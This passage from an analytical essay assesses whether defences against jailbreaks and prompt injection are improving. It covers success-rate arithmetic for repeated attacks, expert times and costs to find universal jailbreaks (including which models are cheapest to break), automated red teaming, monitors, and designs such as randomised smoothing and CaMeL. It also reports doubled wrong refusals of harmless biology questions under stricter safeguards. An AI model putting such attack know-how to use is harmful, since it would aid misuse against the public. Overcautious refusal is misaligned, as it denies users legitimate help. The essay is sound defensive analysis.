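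The definition also leaves out how much harm a successful attack does. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a British government test in which AI models tried to take over a simulated, well-protected company network. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $429. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of GPT-5.6, failed every time. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network, so a real company might well have stopped the attack. Still, a jailbreak that unlocks Astra's hacking skills is worth far more to a criminal than one that unlocks Sol's. If jailbreaks become twice as expensive and ten times as useful, the definition above counts that as a gain for defenders, even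 though the public may be worse off.

### Small failure rates and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeed 0.05% of the time, which gives an attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a 3.8% success rate for "stronger" injections, which gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

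Astra does better. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the share of indirect injections that the model resists rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and it resists 99.99% of direct ones. (A rate of 96.23% leaves 3.77% of attacks successful, so this is probably the same measurement as The Decoder's 3.8%.) The last three columns below come from the formula:

| Attack and target | Success per attempt | Over 100 attempts | Over 1,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
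|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 5% | 39% | 1,386 |
| Direct, GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 6,931 |
| Indirect, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8% | 98% | Nearly 100% | 18 |
| Indirect, GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 19% | 88% | 330 |

An attacker using indirect injections would need about 18 times as many attempts against Astra as against Sol. But OpenAI used evaluations introduced with GPT-5.6, and it also trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach. The improvement is therefore against a familiar attacker, which does not fully meet the definition.

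Gray Swan, the security firm behind the injection competition, supplied an outside test with 1,810 attacks collected in early 2026. The estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 27.0% against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. Astra's lower rate is a good sign, but people wrote these attacks before Astra came out and so couldn't adapt them to it.

Real attempts are rarely independent. For an attacker who doesn't learn, the formula gives an upper limit, because repeated attempts tend to succeed on the same easy cases, as in the earlier email assistant example.

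Learning has the opposite effect. If p changes from one attempt to the next, the chance of at least one success becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

An attacker who starts with a 0.05% chance of success per attempt, and raises that chance by a tenth after every reply, has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, compared with 2.5% for an attacker who learns nothing. The rate of improvement is hypothetical, but attackers with a memory did far better than those without one in Jain and colleagues' contests. A low average success rate is therefore little reassurance if the attacker can see the result and try again.

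Operators can respond by closing suspicious accounts. If each failed attempt gets the account closed with probability b, the chance of a success before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p) · b)

With b at 1%, an attacker whose p is 0.05% has about a 5% chance of success per account, and one whose p is 3.8% has an 80% chance. Bans therefore protect a model much more when it is already robust. With 20 accounts, the attacker with the lower p has a 62% chance, so bans work partly by making attackers pay for more accounts.

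An operator can also make later attempts harder without banning anyone. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of requests and gives its monitors more context. p then falls with repeated attempts, provided the attacker keeps using the same account.

Account bans do almost nothing against indirect injection, because someone who sends a hostile email doesn't need an account with the AI company. If they sent it to 10,000 people and each copy had a 0.21% chance of hijacking the recipient's assistant, they could expect about 21 victims. The outcomes aren't independent, though, if the assistants run the same model on much the same task. The expected number of victims stays the same, but one email may fail on nearly all the assistants while another hijacks thousands.

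### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has come closest to measuring what the definition requires. Its red team attacks new leading models with any method available and records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from late 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts found a universal jailbreak for the older system in 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

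This is strong evidence of progress in one area, preventing biological misuse, but it comes from only two systems, and AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both. The 10 minutes also don't include the time it took to discover the attack, since the experts used one that was already public. For the newer system, they had to develop a new attack.

But the attackers may also have improved in those six months. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that his red team at AISI builds more sophisticated attacks every time defenders make progress. If the team was better equipped for the second test, the 40-fold increase understates how much the defences improved.

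Davies gives some further times in the same talk, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) has a newer one:

| Target | Kind of request | Time experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Older of AISI's two systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One model in Davies's talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
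| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot, spring 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |

The last row could mean that strong safeguards have spread from biology to hacking, or that the time needed to break the best models stopped rising after 2025. One newspaper figure isn't enough to tell which, especially when it's unclear whether the jailbreak was universal. AISI listed no newer series among its red-team posts up to late November 2026.

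AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so more hours of work haven't yet produced a model that the team can't break. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Expert hours become a less useful measure of attack difficulty as attackers automate. The New York Times watched four AISI experts try to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the next jailbreak may need a lot of computing but hardly any expert time. Counting only hours could then make attacks seem to be getting easier just because a machine has taken over the work.

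Human attackers still matter, and as a group they outdid the automated search in the twelve-defence study. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that when the company held its first competition in September 2024, some models could be broken within minutes, and skilled contestants could usually break even the best within about a day. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, says that models have since become substantially more robust and that fewer people can now attack them, partly because the targets are now agents, which take more technical skill to set up and attack than chatbots do.

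Gray Swan earns money by testing models, so Fredrikson has some incentive to describe the work as difficult. Prize money has also risen, from $40,000 in the earlier injection competition to $300,000 in the one Kahn describes. This fits with attacks becoming harder, but the sponsors may just have more to spend.

### Models that are still cheap to break

Not all AI companies have matched the progress of the best-defended ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four leading models by what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI built software that recombines the components of known jailbreaks, then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

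| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below about $14,000 |

Grok's price for hacking alone was $24. Some of the successful jailbreaks used components that FAR.AI says anyone could find in public forums and code repositories in about 15 minutes.

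The $14,000 is the estimated cost of an unsuccessful search, not the price of a known jailbreak. It also applies only to FAR.AI's software, which assumes an attacker who puts in little effort. AISI's experts needed about six hours to break a slightly earlier OpenAI model, which comes to $3,000 even at $500 an hour. The two tests used different models and criteria, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a skilled person can still be cheaper than an automated search through known tricks. FAR.AI itself found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models.

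FAR.AI tested all four models at a single point in time, so its figures cannot show a trend. They do show that the difference between companies in July 2026 was larger than the 40-fold difference AISI had found between its two systems. An industry average hides this difference, which matters because someone who wants help with a weapon can try several models and use the most weakly defended one that knows the answer.

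With prompt injection, by contrast, the victim chooses the assistant, and the attacker has to deal with whichever model reads the malicious email. A company therefore protects itself by switching from a weak model to a strong one, whereas a chatbot that refuses a jailbreak doesn't protect the public if another chatbot accepts it.

AISI also found large differences between kinds of request, because some monitors look for only one kind of misuse. Categories with few legitimate uses are also easier to block, since a strict filter annoys few people. A company can truthfully report that its biological safeguards have improved even though old jailbreaks still work on its model for other kinds of request.

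More capable models don't automatically resist attacks better. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often human attackers beat them in a Gray Swan competition. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), with GPQA scores accounting for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. This is hard to reconcile with Panfilov and colleagues' curve, in which a target's exam score matters a great deal, although that study used automated attackers and different models. AISI and Davies both credit the improvement mostly to deliberate investment in defences.

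### What each side has

The usual argument that an attacker needs only one success holds for an injection that makes an agent send a payment, since the money is gone after one action. It is weaker for complicated crimes, where the attacker may need many successes and the defender may need to notice only one of them. OpenAI assumes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, specific help with many steps, so it worries less about any single answer that gets past a safeguard. If an attacker needs 20 harmful answers and each has an independent 5% chance of alerting the operator, the chance of getting all 20 unnoticed is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. A universal jailbreak removes much of the defender's advantage if it works as reliably on the monitors as on the model.

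Attackers can also adapt to a defence after it is released, but the developer of a hosted model can then update it. AISI reports the jailbreaks it finds to the companies, which fix them and have AISI test the fixes. A new jailbreak is therefore more useful to an attacker the longer it stays secret. A developer can also keep every old jailbreak and rerun them all on each new model. OpenAI did this with Astra and found no significant regressions.

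Developers can search for new attacks on a scale that few outsiders could afford. One part of OpenAI's automated red teaming of Astra took an estimated 200,000 hours on data-centre graphics processors, or about 23 years on a single processor. That estimate covers only the computing for Astra's answers, not for the models that attacked it. Many of the attackers had access to Astra's hidden reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders don't have. The red teaming found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. The company concedes that some universal jailbreaks will probably always exist, and aims to make finding one slow and expensive.

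Hosted models also have several layers of protection. One is the model's own refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Another is separate monitors that check conversations and can block answers. If a monitor missed one in ten of the harmful answers Astra gave, and the two layers failed independently, only 0.85% of such jailbreaks would get through both. If the same jailbreaks fool both layers, the figure could be as high as 8.5%. OpenAI trains the biological refusals separately from the monitors to make shared failures less likely.

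Stronger safeguards also block more harmless requests. For the biological requests that OpenAI classes as severe, unsafe answers fell from 5.7% with Sol to 0.2% with Astra, while wrong refusals of harmless biology questions doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. Most people would accept that trade, but it means some of the safety gain came from greater caution.

Defenders lose nearly all of these advantages once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can cheaply train away its refusals and run it without the monitors. The developer sees no logs, can't ban anyone and can't recall the copies. AISI has therefore seen much less progress in defending open models. Developers could keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can output less of it. Early results are encouraging, but it isn't yet clear how well developers can do this without also removing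 useful knowledge.

Open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025, according to outside data that AISI cites. So even perfect safeguards on closed models might delay some kinds of misuse by only that long. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" and considers it valuable because it gives others time to prepare, for example by fixing software that the new models could attack.

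The lag also affects automated attacks. Attackers outside the leading companies usually have to use an open model, or a closed one that may refuse to help. OpenAI can attack its unreleased model with another of its best models. If success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, as Panfilov and colleagues argue, the developer starts several months ahead.

### Defences that don't have to recognise an attack

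The defences described so far depend on a model or filter detecting that something is wrong, and clever wording can always make that harder. Some defences instead guarantee a result for every attack within stated limits, however the attacker found it.

Certified robustness does this for images. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has an ordinary classifier label them all and picks the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label, p_B that of the runner-up, and σ the strength of the noise. No perturbation smaller than

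R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The guarantee works because a small change to the original image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes.

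R is a distance over the whole image (the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1), and in practice it is small. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each). If a change of 0.5 is spread evenly across the picture, each value changes by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The perturbations in the usual ImageNet test, with an ε of 4/255, can reach a distance of about 6, twelve times the certified radius. A sticker on a road sign is also well outside the guarantee.

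More noise gives a larger radius, but it obscures the image and so lowers the classifier's accuracy. Certifying one image also means running the classifier thousands of times.

Text has no natural equivalent of a small distance, so *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies against added tokens instead. In the simplest case, the system deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and blocks the prompt if a filter flags any version. If an attacker has added a 20-token suffix to a harmful request, and the limit is at least 20, one version is the original request, so the prompt is blocked if the filter recognises that request as harmful. This covers GCG's suffixes up to the chosen length, but not PAIR, which rewrites the request as a story so that the original never appears. Each extra check also adds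 a chance of blocking a harmless prompt by mistake.

CaMeL, which the twelve-defence study left out, protects agents by controlling what they can do. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the latest invoice to the address in a supplier's email:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program finds the invoice, gets the address from the email and sends the message.
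2. A separate model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so a hostile instruction in the email can't make it do anything else.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps a label on every piece of data, recording where it came from and who is allowed to see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against security rules. A rule might say that invoices can go only to addresses the user already has on file.

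The labels are necessary because a fixed plan doesn't stop every attack. A hostile email can't add a step to the program, but it can make the second model extract the attacker's address, and the program would then send the invoice there. The rule in the last step would block this or require the user's approval first.

If the rules forbid an action, p in the repeated-attempt formula is zero, so more attempts don't improve the attacker's chance of success. This assumes that the rules are correct and the interpreter has no bugs.

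CaMeL made agents moderately less useful in the published tests. An agent using it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens. People also have to write the rules for each tool, and a user who gets too many requests for approval may start approving everything. CaMeL's fixed plans rule out open-ended requests, and it can't ensure that what the agent reads is true. If a hostile email contains a false deadline, the agent may still repeat it in a summary.

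### Whether more investment favours defence

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model what happens in land invasions and attacks on software flaws when both sides invest more. In these models, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that this matters for AI because some uses of AI amount to scaling up existing capabilities.

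A simple calculation shows how this can happen with flaws. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, each side independently finds any given one with probability q, and the defender fixes every weakness it finds. The attacker can then use 100 · q · (1 − q) of them on average:

| Chance that each side finds a given weakness | Usable weaknesses, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
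| 10% | 9 | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides have searched only a little, further searching mostly finds weaknesses the other side has missed. When both have searched thoroughly, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds. The last column shows that an attacker who needs only one weakness keeps the advantage much longer than the average suggests.

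The crucial assumption is that the weaknesses run out. Software has a limited number of flaws at any one time, and a good patch removes one for everyone who installs it. But a language model accepts practically unlimited texts, and training it against one trick may not stop a related one. If developers release a new model every few months, each release may also give attackers a new set of weaknesses.

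Rando and colleagues are pessimistic for related reasons. In early 2025 they argued that a decade of work had not solved even the simple problem of small perturbations to images. They expected the problem to be worse for language models, because failures are harder to define and prevent, and defences are harder to evaluate. They warned that another decade could pass without meaningful progress.

They were right about measurement, because AISI counts expert hours, FAR.AI counts dollars and OpenAI counts the share of its own model's attacks that fail, and nobody can convert one measure into another. Their prediction about progress looks too pessimistic for the best-defended products, at least if making attacks harder counts as meaningful progress. But much of that progress came from putting monitors around the model and testing it more intensively, and the underlying weakness remains.

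Wallace and colleagues are far more optimistic. They say that GPT-Red has started a "flywheel" for safety, in which today's models help to make the next ones more robust. The steady fall in GPT-Red's success rate fits this, and so does Gray Swan's outside test. But they also report that OpenAI found new threats to existing models as it scaled up the training. If larger searches still find new kinds of attack, OpenAI hasn't yet found all the weaknesses.

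Attackers can benefit from better models too. The agents in *Claudini* were commercial models that anyone could rent, and every stronger open model gives outsiders a stronger attacker. To pull ahead, defenders have to gain more from each round of training than attackers do from each new public model. OpenAI's figures measure only its own gains. Davies, who has attacked most of the leading companies' models, thinks defenders are still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers and expects attacks to keep getting more complex.

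FAR.AI's results suggest that some developers have invested too little in defence to test the theory. Every weakness it found belongs to a known type, and other companies already use defences against all of them. The $58 cost of attacking Grok 4.5 therefore shows only that a company can release a leading model without using existing defences, not that defence is hopeless. More spending on known defences could raise that cost even if attackers never run out of new attacks. This would help open models much less, because a developer can't fix copies that others have downloaded, and attackers can keep searching those copies for weaknesses for as long as anyone uses them.
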